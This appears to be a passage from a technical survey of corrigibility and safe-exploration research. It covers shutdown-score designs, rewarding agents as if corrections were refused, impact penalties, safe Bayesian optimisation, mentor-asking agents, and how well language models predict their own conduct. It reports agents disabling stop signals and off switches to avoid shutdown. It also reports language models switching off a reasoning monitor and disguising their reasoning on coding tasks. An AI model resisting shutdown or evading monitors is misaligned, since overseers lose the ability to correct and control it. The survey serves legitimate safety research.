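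Suppose the learned deference score is right in 9,999 of 10,000 training cases but mistakes one unapproved action for waiting. That action scores +1 instead of −1, and the score has a weight of 3, so the action's total is too high by 6. The mean-squared error is only 36/10,000 = 0.0036. But if the action is worth the full 1 on the task, the robot values it at 4.01, while asking a supervisor who would refuse is worth 4.00. So the robot seeks out chances to take the action and takes it whenever it can, even though the case appeared just once in 10,000 training cases.

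Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses the same problem for predictions about the world. A predictor can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about actions that were rare in its training. An agent that plans with it tends to pick exactly the actions whose results it overrates. If results run from 0 to 1, the error in the predicted value of a plan is at most

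$$\delta(c) + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the average training error, in bits, beyond that of an ideal predictor, and $\delta(c)$ is the chance that the plan leads somewhere more than $c$ times as likely under the plan as it was in training. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and $c$ is 10, a plan that never leads to such a place has an error of at most 0.06. If the plan has a 30% chance of leading to one, the limit rises to 0.36, and reducing $\eta$ would not remove the extra 0.3. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped.

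This matters for stop commands because they are rare. If one arrives in 1 of 1,000 training runs, the prediction error after a command can be up to 1,000 times the average. Rare surroundings can multiply this factor. If the robot is also working in a building that makes up 1% of its training, the error can be up to 100,000 times the average.

Suwandi also considers an agent that hands control to a mentor when the value it predicts crosses a threshold. If designers know the largest possible error in that value, they can shift the threshold to allow for it. The agent then never skips a handover that an ideal predictor would have made, though it makes some unnecessary ones. But Suwandi gives an example showing that handing over at the right moments does not guarantee that the agent avoids the same harmful events.

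### A switch that only seems to work

Nayebi's switch-access score depends on what the robot believes about the switch, so a robot with a false belief can get a perfect score. Suppose the household robot asks whether it may vacuum behind the router, and its owner agrees. The robot unplugs the router, wrongly believing that its stop signal comes over the mobile network. This cuts the chance that the switch works from 99% to 0%, but the robot still puts it at 99%, so it scores 0, the best possible.

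This would not count as a failure under Theorem 2, because the robot waited for approval, told no lies and foresaw no side effects. Nayebi assumes in the proof that waiting never disables the switch, but the action that follows the waiting can disable it.

The truthfulness score is stricter because Nayebi compares the robot's statements with the actual state of the world. If the robot mistakenly told its owner that the switch still worked, it would expect to score +1 but would score −1. Someone who tested the switch could discover the mistake.

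The original version of the switch-access score compares the robot's beliefs before and after its move. Suppose electricians are about to disconnect the switch for an hour. The robot's estimate will fall if it does nothing, so it has a reason to want them to stop. The 2026 version removes this reason by comparing the robot's estimate after its move with the estimate it would expect if it did nothing.

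*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests that separate monitors could estimate what would happen if the robot did nothing. These estimates alone would not catch the unplugged router, because the monitors would correctly report 99%, the robot would wrongly report 99% after its move, and the two figures would match. The monitors would also have to check the switch afterwards, for example by sending a test signal after each job.

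Both versions penalise any change in the estimate, including an improvement. Nayebi presents this as a way to stop the agent from accumulating options. But a robot that repairs a switch it knows to be broken moves its estimate from 0 to 1 and scores −1, the same score it would get for breaking a working switch. With a weight of 2, that penalty is far larger than any reward the robot could get from the task. Nayebi's robot could report a broken switch, as Soares and colleagues wanted, but would have a reason not to repair it.

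### What happens over many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the bound to $T$ rounds with a discount factor of $\gamma$. It assumes that any agent the robot creates copies all five scores. The chance of at least one failure is at most

$$\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)C_\Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}+\dots+\frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}\right).$$

$C_\Delta$ is calculated like $C$, but from smaller gaps. A failure now might improve the scores in later rounds, so the proof subtracts from each gap the most that those rounds could change:

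$$\frac{2\gamma\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every gap must stay above zero. With the original weights, the smallest gap is 0.08 and the weights add up to 6.11, so $\gamma$ must be below about 0.0065. The next round then counts for less than 1% as much as the present one, so the theorem covers only an agent that hardly looks ahead.

Better weights help a little. The smallest gap is at most $\alpha_4$, and the weights add up to more than $4\alpha_4$ because the first three are larger than the fourth. This keeps $\gamma$ below 1/9 whatever weights the designers choose. Nayebi's proof gives a limit of 1/3, but Nayebi considers the effect of each weight separately. For agents that look further ahead, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but does not work out a bound.

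The bound also worsens very quickly as the number of rounds increases. With $\gamma = 0.005$, keeping the failure rate below 10% requires a combined error of less than 0.000009 over two rounds and less than 0.00000005 over three. As in Tětek and colleagues' result on self-modification, this happens because a large mistake in a later round can show up as only a small planner error.

Two other parts of Theorem 3 are even weaker. One limits the gradual loss of human control, provided that none of the listed failures occurs. Nayebi represents this loss by a meter running from 0 to 1, and over ten rounds the formula still allows about a 95% chance that the meter gets close to 1. The other part gives conditions under which the robot is sure to do at least as much good as shutting down. The task must be worth the maximum, $B$, in every round, and even then the permitted error is zero, because the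 proof allows for shutdown being worth as much as $B$.

An agent that considered each round on its own would avoid the worst of this. Theorem 2 would apply to every round, so the limits would add up. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, the failure rate would be at most 0.13% per round and 13% over 100 rounds. But such an agent would do badly at any task that takes several steps, unless its reward for each step already accounted for what would follow.

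### Rewarding actions as if corrections were refused

Hudson's method provides that kind of reward. In symbols, an agent that takes action $a$ receives

$$R(a) = Q(a,\text{refuse}) + \delta \quad\text{if it accepts,}\qquad R(a) = Q(a,\text{refuse}) \quad\text{if it refuses.}$$

Here $Q(a,\text{refuse})$ is the total future reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it refused corrections, and $\delta$ is the bonus for accepting them. Because $Q$ includes the action's later effects, an agent that cares only about this immediate reward can still carry out long tasks.

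In this example, the warehouse robot can drive straight to a shelf, with a 90% chance of receiving a stop signal on the way, or first take a detour to block the signal. Reaching the shelf is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, and the bonus is 0.5.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under Hudson's method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drive straight and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Drive straight and accept | 1 | 10.5 |
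| Block the signal and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Block the signal and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses the signal, and would block the signal if it could not refuse. Under Hudson's method, the robot drives straight to the shelf and stops if someone asks it to. Hudson proves that when no corrections arrive, the new goal produces results as good as those of the original goal.

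In practice, the agent has to estimate $Q$. Hudson suggests a neural network with one part that chooses actions and another, the *critic*, that predicts their value. Suppose the critic overrates driving straight by $e_1$ and blocking the signal by $e_2$. Accepting still beats refusing by the bonus of 0.5, because both rewards contain the same estimate. But blocking the signal beats driving straight when

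$$9+e_2+0.5 > 10+e_1+0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad e_2-e_1>1.$$

If no estimate is off by more than $e$, the robot won't block the signal as long as $2e$ is less than the value it loses by blocking it, so here it can tolerate errors below 0.5. Larger errors do no harm if they are the same for every option, as when a critic overrates everything by 5. Raising the bonus to 100 wouldn't let the robot tolerate larger errors, because it gets the bonus on both routes.

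Designers can raise the tolerance by making the signal harder to block. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a plain-language account of the method, recommends a network of signals, such as several shutdown buttons and a switch that triggers if anything disrupts them. If the robot lost 4 units by blocking them all, it could tolerate errors of up to 2. The tolerance disappears if blocking brings a benefit of its own. For example, a household robot that gains 0.5 by cleaning behind its router will unplug the router, and so block the signal, even if the critic is perfect.

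### Learning what refusal is worth

The critic has to predict what happens after the agent refuses a correction, even though a well-behaved agent never refuses one. A reader of *Defining corrigible and useful goals* objects that designers would first have to run the agent for many steps in a setting where it is not corrigible, which seems feasible only in a simulation. The reply is that training can start from a model that already understands the world well, and that the danger of training outside a simulation is not specific to this method.

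Hudson also points out that accepting and refusing lead to the same results when no signal arrives, so the critic can learn about refusal from those runs. But with a 90% chance of a signal, only a tenth of the runs that drive straight to the shelf provide this evidence, while every run that blocks the signal provides evidence about blocking. The critic's estimate for driving straight may therefore be less accurate, and if it is too low by more than 1, the robot has a reason to block the signal.

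### Tests in small worlds and on language models

In one grid world, agents that had to accept shutdown usually disabled the signal first. Agents with Hudson's reward accepted shutdown there in 92% of 64 runs and reached the target in the rest, while ordinary agents accepted it in 8%. When there was no shutdown signal, agents with Hudson's reward always reached the target, so accepting corrections did not make them worse at the task.

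In the version with a second, unofficial shutdown tile, agents with Hudson's reward accepted the official signal in 89% of runs, but in two of the 64 runs they pushed the button that disabled that signal. Hudson doesn't explain these two cases. A critic that overrated the detour could have caused them, but so could habits from early training, which included routes to the buttons. An experimenter could test these explanations by adding known errors to the critic's estimates and checking whether agents start to block the signal at the predicted error size.

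The fruit-picking experiment tested whether agents would accept a new goal. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that left unripe fruit alone. Agents with Hudson's reward switched in 95% to 98% of test runs, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents switched in about 5%. Agents that could not refuse the request avoided triggering it. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. A large reward for switching worked almost as well as Hudson's method where fruit was plentiful, but the switching rate fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

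Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so on 73% of problems. With a prompt based on Hudson's method, the figure fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

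These results are less informative about the method than the grid-world results, because the prompt explicitly instructed the models to leave the monitor on and no critic calculated a reward for them. The instruction was to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". Even so, Kimi-K2.5 switched the monitor off on two of the 64 problems.

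## Learning in an unknown world without losing the off switch

Hudson's method tolerates small errors in an agent's value estimates, but the agent must first learn estimates that are accurate enough. An agent in an unfamiliar environment learns what its actions do partly by trying them, and one of those actions may disable its stop signal even if the agent has no reason to resist shutdown.

Suppose the household robot finds ten plugs behind a desk and doesn't know that one of them powers the router that carries its stop signal. If it learns by pulling out each plug in turn, it will cut the signal. Its reward for cleaning stays the same, so it doesn't learn that it has made a mistake. Its owner may find out only when a stop command fails, and by then the robot may have done something irreversible.

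### Why trial and error breaks down

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. No learning method can guarantee a good result unless the agent has another source of information.

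Most guarantees in learning theory assume that this situation never arises. Some require that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that somebody regularly returns it to its starting point. These guarantees, like the one for Q-learning, rely on the agent trying everything. Other guarantees limit *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with a better policy, but measure it only from the situations the agent actually reaches. An agent in Hell has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

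An average can also make an irreversible mistake look negligible. A standard guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If a robot loses 1 unit by cutting its stop signal once in a million steps, its average regret is only a millionth of a unit. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore sets a stricter goal, which is that the total extra chance of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, shrinks towards zero as runs get longer.

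To meet such a goal, designers have to assume something in advance about how the unknown world behaves. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without such assumptions.

### Penalties for changing what the agent can do

One assumption is that harmful actions usually change what an agent could achieve afterwards. Someone who breaks a vase, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves vases. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this idea in a method called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Nayebi's caution score adapts. Besides its ordinary reward, $R$, the agent gets a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most it could still earn under auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent compares this with doing nothing,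 written $\varnothing$, and maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The fraction is the change in what the agent could achieve, relative to what it could achieve by doing nothing. Designers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much the change matters. In small grid worlds, as few as five random goals made the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it.

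The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals, so that it discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. If an agent expects people to switch it off unless it hides, hiding increases its ability to pursue every goal. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this, and in Turner and colleagues' tests an agent with such a penalty disabled its off switch.

The simplest version of AUP disabled the switch too. In that test, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of only 1, even though the agent will be shut down if it keeps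 waiting. The agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at those settings it did not reach its goal in any of the grids.

Turner and colleagues fixed this by making the agent look further ahead. It compares what happens if it acts once and then does nothing for several steps with what happens if it does nothing throughout. The agents that passed the test this way had a perfect model of their small world.

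With an imperfect model, the penalty can disappear. Suppose the household robot can gain 0.1 by unplugging the router to vacuum behind it. It knows that the router carries its stop signal, and it puts the chance that its owner is about to stop it at $p$. Each auxiliary goal is worth 100 if the robot keeps running and 0 if it stops. Doing nothing is then worth $100(1-p)$ and unplugging the router is worth 100. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests, the penalty is

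$$0.67\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the robot puts $p$ at 50%, the penalty is 0.67 and it leaves the router alone. If it puts $p$ at 1%, the penalty is about 0.007 and it unplugs the router. Its decision changes at a $p$ of about 13%, so its behaviour again depends on how likely it thinks shutdown is. If the robot doesn't know that the router carries the signal, it calculates a penalty of zero for any value of $p$.

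*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises $\lambda$ after each observed failure. This limits how often failures happen in the long run but can't undo the first one.

An agent also has to learn the values in the formula. The agents in *Conservative Agency* learned them by acting at random for 4,000 episodes, each starting afresh, so they could disable the off switch many times without consequences. Turner and colleagues say they are concerned with what the agent does after learning, and that designers could combine AUP with methods for avoiding mistakes during training.

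### Exploring outwards from a safe start

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, is one such method. It starts from options known to be safe and tries a new one only when its measurements indicate that the new one is safe too. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robots and brain stimulation devices.

Suppose the warehouse robot wants to explore while staying within range of its stop signal. The signal strength has to be at least 20, and it is 50 where the robot stands. The designers assume that the strength never changes by more than 2 units per metre. The robot can therefore safely go up to (50 − 20)/2 = 15 metres, take another measurement there, and extend the safe region from that point. In general, the algorithm accepts a new option $x'$ if it has already accepted some option $x$ for which

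$$\ell(x) - L\cdot d(x,x') \ge h.$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is a cautious estimate of how safe $x$ is, $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two options, $h$ is the minimum safe level, and $L$ is the assumed limit on the rate of change, called a *Lipschitz bound*. If a steel door makes the signal fall by 5 units per metre, the signal drops below 20 after 6 metres. A robot that measures only when it arrives will go the full 15 metres and may be out of reach.

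*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves the guarantee for a related algorithm. With a probability that the designers choose, such as 99%, every option it ever tries is safe. The proof requires a safe starting set, limited measurement noise and a known bound, $B$, on the *norm* of the unknown function. The norm is a single number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The algorithm uses $B$ to decide how far its best estimate, $\mu(x)$, could be from the truth:

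$$\mu(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma(x), \qquad \beta = B + \text{a term for noise}.$$

$\sigma(x)$ is the estimate's uncertainty at $x$, which is smaller near points the algorithm has already measured. If $B$ is too low, the error band is too narrow and the truth may lie outside it.

Engineers often have some idea how fast a signal can fade, but they have no established way to work out its norm. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of had replaced $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, such as always using 2, which invalidates the guarantee. They tested the consequences by running each method 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions whose true norm was 10. The versions that used a norm bound were supposed to fail in at most 1% of runs.

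| How the algorithm judged safety | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, on the worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Lipschitz bound and noise limit only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

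The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. With the norm bound set too low, the algorithm failed on the worst function 13 times as often as the guarantee allows, although the average failure rate of 0.86% looks acceptable. Someone with one robot in one building faces a single function and can't tell in advance whether it is one of the bad ones. Setting the bound too high was safe, but in about two thirds of runs the algorithm never got started.

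The last row shows Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, which uses only a Lipschitz bound and a limit on measurement error to decide what is safe. If the warehouse robot's measurements could be wrong by 5 units, it would go at most (50 − 5 − 20)/2 = 12.5 metres. This algorithm also found better options than SafeOpt did with the correct norm. However, the researchers calculated the Lipschitz bound from the true function and added 10%, so the tests don't show what happens when that bound is wrong. The robot also couldn't safely find the bound by experiment, because even its first experiments would have to be safe.

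Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while they depend on a norm bound. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the bound from data in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and picks a bound near the top of the range of their norms. They prove that this is safe with high probability if the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. That condition may not hold in the warehouse, because a signal that fades smoothly across an open floor and then drops sharply at a steel door could have a larger norm than nearly all the random functions that fit the measurements from the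 open floor.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review from September 2026, notes that finding a Lipschitz bound isn't easy either. For some off switches, no such bound exists. Signal strength changes gradually with distance, but pulling out the router's plug takes the signal from full strength to nothing in one step. The robot can't pull the plug out a little way to learn how close it is to losing the signal.

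### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The robot could ask someone about the plug instead of testing it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assumes the worst about unfamiliar actions and can hand any decision to a *mentor*, such as a person.

The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step it selects worlds from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, $\beta$ (unrelated to SafeOpt's $\beta$). It then looks for the plan whose worst result across those worlds is best.

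Suppose the robot thinks a plug has a 90% chance of powering a lamp, a 6% chance of powering a fan, and a 4% chance of powering something whose loss would end all reward forever. The lamp and the fan together cover 96%. If $\beta$ is 0.95, that is enough, so the robot ignores the third possibility and may pull the plug. If $\beta$ is 0.97, it has to include the third possibility. The worst result of pulling the plug is then zero reward, so it does something else or asks.

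To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent picks one possible world and one possible mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and estimates what that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks when that estimate exceeds its own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or when its worst-case result is zero whatever it does.

Theorem 11 limits the chance that the agent ever causes an event, $E$, that has never happened before:

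$$P(\text{agent causes } E \text{ first}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

The agent initially gives the true world, $\mu$, probability $w(\mu)$. The number $c_E$ is the initial probability of a second world divided by $w(\mu)$. This second world is identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. Before $E$ happens, the agent's observations are equally likely in both worlds, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second world stays among those that the agent considers, and in that world nothing the agent could do is worse than causing $E$.

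The designers don't have to describe $E$ to the agent. For example, the theorem covers the robot cutting its stop signal if nobody has yet had it do so, even if the robot doesn't know what a stop signal is. The only condition on $E$ is that a program within set limits on time and memory could recognise it from what the agent has seen and done.

But the theorem requires the true world to be on the agent's list. If it isn't, $w(\mu)$ is zero and the formula gives no limit. A small $w(\mu)$ can also make the limit useless. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.95 gives a limit of 50, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The designers would need a $\beta$ of 0.99999 to bring the limit down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while at the start. If that raised the probability of the true world to 50%, a $\beta$ of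 0.9995 would give the same 1% limit.

The protection also ends once $E$ has happened. Suppose the owner, acting as mentor, has the robot unplug the router to reset it. The robot sees that its rewards continue, which rules out the second world. It then no longer has this reason to leave the router plugged in.

The theorem also makes an exception for the mentor's own decisions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, but the agent learns to choose heads more often because heads earns twice the reward. Anyone watching the choices will eventually become 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably leave the choice that brings the observer to 99% to the mentor. Similarly, a robot might push furniture against a cable until carrying out its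 owner's next routine instruction would pull the cable out.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor would from the same position, and that the chance that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. They don't say how long either will take. The calculations are also far too slow for realistic lists of worlds.

### How rare the questions can become

Plaut and colleagues replace the list of worlds with a measure of how similar two situations are. Their 2024 paper first shows that, in general, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one.

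The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. With numbers the proof allows, each wrong decision adds at most a 0.005% chance of catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is only about 0.001%.

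The result changes if the mentor follows a rule from a known set that is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn. In Plaut and colleagues' positive result, the agent runs such an algorithm to propose an action. The agent then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help.

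This works because of an assumption called *local generalization*. Write $m(s)$ for the mentor's choice in situation $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ there. For any other situation $s'$,

$$|\mu(s,m(s)) - \mu(s,m(s'))| \le L\cdot\|s-s'\|.$$

In words, using advice from $s'$ in situation $s$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between them. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the rule about asking limits the risk from each one. If each situation is a list of $n$ numbers, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe over $T$ steps, compared with the mentor's, is at most proportional to

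$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T.$$

This expression goes to zero as $T$ grows, but very slowly when $n$ is large. With $n = 10$, it rises until $T$ reaches about 1.3 billion steps and then begins to fall.

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also do their job well, in worlds where mistakes can be permanent and nobody resets the agent. Both the reward lost compared with the mentor and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, an agent making a million decisions would ask about 32,000 questions if $n$ is 1, 100,000 if $n$ is 2, and 530,000 if $n$ is 10. Plaut and colleagues describe the growth as "only barely sublinear" for large $n$, and suggest that letting the agent learn from data beforehand could greatly reduce it.

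All of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the owner doesn't know that the router carries the stop signal, they will tell the robot to go ahead. Cohen and Hutter point out a related risk in relying on a mentor to step in. A mentor who never does anything dangerous may still fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions by the agent.

### Two plugs that look alike

An agent that asks only about unfamiliar situations needs to recognize them. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped just above 3 mm, an agent that compared spots only by size would wrongly treat the two as alike. A better description of the situation would place them far apart.

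The household robot can make the same mistake with plugs. Suppose it asks about a lamp, and its owner tells it to unplug the lamp and vacuum behind it. It then comes to the router, whose plug has nearly the same size and position. The robot calculates a distance of 0.1 between the two situations and asks only when the distance is above 0.2, so it unplugs the router without asking.

Local generalization might still hold here, but only with a large $L$. Unplugging the router lowers the chance of keeping the stop signal from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.1, so $L$ must be at least 10. If the designers had expected an $L$ of 0.5, the true limit on the risk would be at least 20 times the one they calculated. The robot doesn't use $L$ when it decides whether to ask, so it can't detect the difference. If the robot described plugs only by size and the two plugs were the same size, the distance between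 them would be zero and no value of $L$ would work. Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee safety without some assumption of this kind.

Their 2025 algorithm also asks some questions at random in familiar situations, but these would not save the router, because the agent still carries out its own choice and uses the answer only to improve later ones. If the robot also sends its questions through the router, losing the router cuts it off from its mentor as well as the stop signal.

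Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their agent must measure distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Mistaking familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones is much less harmful than the reverse. A robot that saw every plug as unfamiliar would keep interrupting its owner, but it would not cut its signal by mistaking one plug for another.

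### Checking confidence against past mistakes

Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP, has separately suggested that an agent should take an outside view of its own judgement. Before acting on a conclusion, it would check how often it had been right when it reached similar conclusions in similar cases, and trust the new conclusion only to that extent.

Suppose the household robot is 99% sure that nobody needs the router plug. It also has a record of 40 earlier cases in which it was just as sure about a plug it had not seen before, and it was wrong in 8 of them, which suggests a 20% chance of a mistake. With the same stakes as in the example with the boxes, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1.7%. It would therefore ask if it relied on its record, but not if it relied on its own 1% estimate.

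The robot still has to decide which cases count as similar. If it includes 460 familiar plugs that it unplugged without a mistake, its record becomes 8 mistakes in 500 cases, or 1.6%, and it doesn't ask. By counting those plugs, it has again judged the router to be more like the lamp than it is.

The record can also leave out the mistakes that matter most, because it includes only those that somebody noticed and told the robot about. A robot that had cut its own stop signal might never hear about it. A short record without mistakes is therefore weak evidence. Even if the robot had been right in all 40 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1.7% would take about 180 cases without a mistake.

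## How well current AI models predict their own conduct

The household robot was 99% confident in its prediction about the router plug, but a fifth of its earlier predictions at that confidence level had been wrong. Researchers have looked for similar gaps between confidence and accuracy in language models, which underlie most current AI agents. They ask a model what it will do, or how well it will do it, and compare the answer with what happens when they run the model. The theorems assume that an agent can make such forecasts.

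### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character, without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4% of the time on new sets of questions.

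To test whether a model knows things about itself that an observer can't learn, the researchers trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama then predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did.

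Models' ability to predict their own behavior did not extend to longer replies. Even after training, they did no better than simple guessing at predicting the length of a reply or the name of a story's main character. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

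*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models predicted which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. The models did only slightly better than chance. An agent that receives a stop command halfway through a job faces a similar choice between a rule about finishing and a rule about stopping.

### Answers that would fit any model

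Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of behaviour that matters more for safety. They measured how often twelve models did things such as give in to pressure, cheat on tests or lie, across many situations in nine evaluations, and compared several ways of predicting those rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they are unrelated.

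| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---:|
| Its forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its forecast about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

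The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The larger models showed no clear improvement, though the data don't rule out a small one. From a description alone, however, models put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than that of a generic agent.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can compute a single short reply internally and report a property of it, but that no single computation contains information about how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on whether models have special access to their own states mixed.

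A developer who asks a model whether it would accept shutdown is asking how it would behave across situations. The nine evaluations suggest that the model's answer would mostly describe AI assistants in general and would tend to be too favourable. This is an extrapolation, because none of the evaluations measured whether models stop on command. Other models' behaviour in shutdown tests might be a better guide than the model's own answer.

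### Expecting to succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks. A second agent, running on the same model, then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | True success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
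| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Whether overconfidence of this size would stop an agent from asking for help depends on the stakes. The robot with the boxes, for instance, asks whenever it puts the chance of a mistake above about 1.7%. If it were as confident as GPT-5.2-Codex was on average, it would put that chance at 27% and ask. But Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of success before it started work averaged 99%, and a robot that confident would act without asking. If the robot also had Gemini's true success rate of 22%, gaining 10 units from each success and losing 30 from each mistake, it would average 0.22 × 10 − 0.78 × 30, or about −21 units per job.

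Designers could lower all of a model's estimates to match its actual success rate, but that would correct only the average and wouldn't show which jobs the model should ask about. Given one successful and one failed solution chosen at random, GPT-5.2-Codex would give the successful one the higher estimate only about 58% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 51%, where 50% is chance. After the correction, a model that distinguishes them so poorly would give nearly every job the same estimate, so it would ask about nearly all of them or nearly none.

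Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered its overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. For the other two models, it seemed to help distinguish good solutions from bad ones, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

An agent's stated estimate matters for the theorems only if it resembles the estimate that guides its choices. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether it does by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. Success paid $1 and failure lost $1, and each model could solve about half of the tasks. A model that accepted every contract would roughly break even, while one that correctly predicted which tasks it could solve, and accepted only those, would earn an average of about 50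 cents per contract offered.

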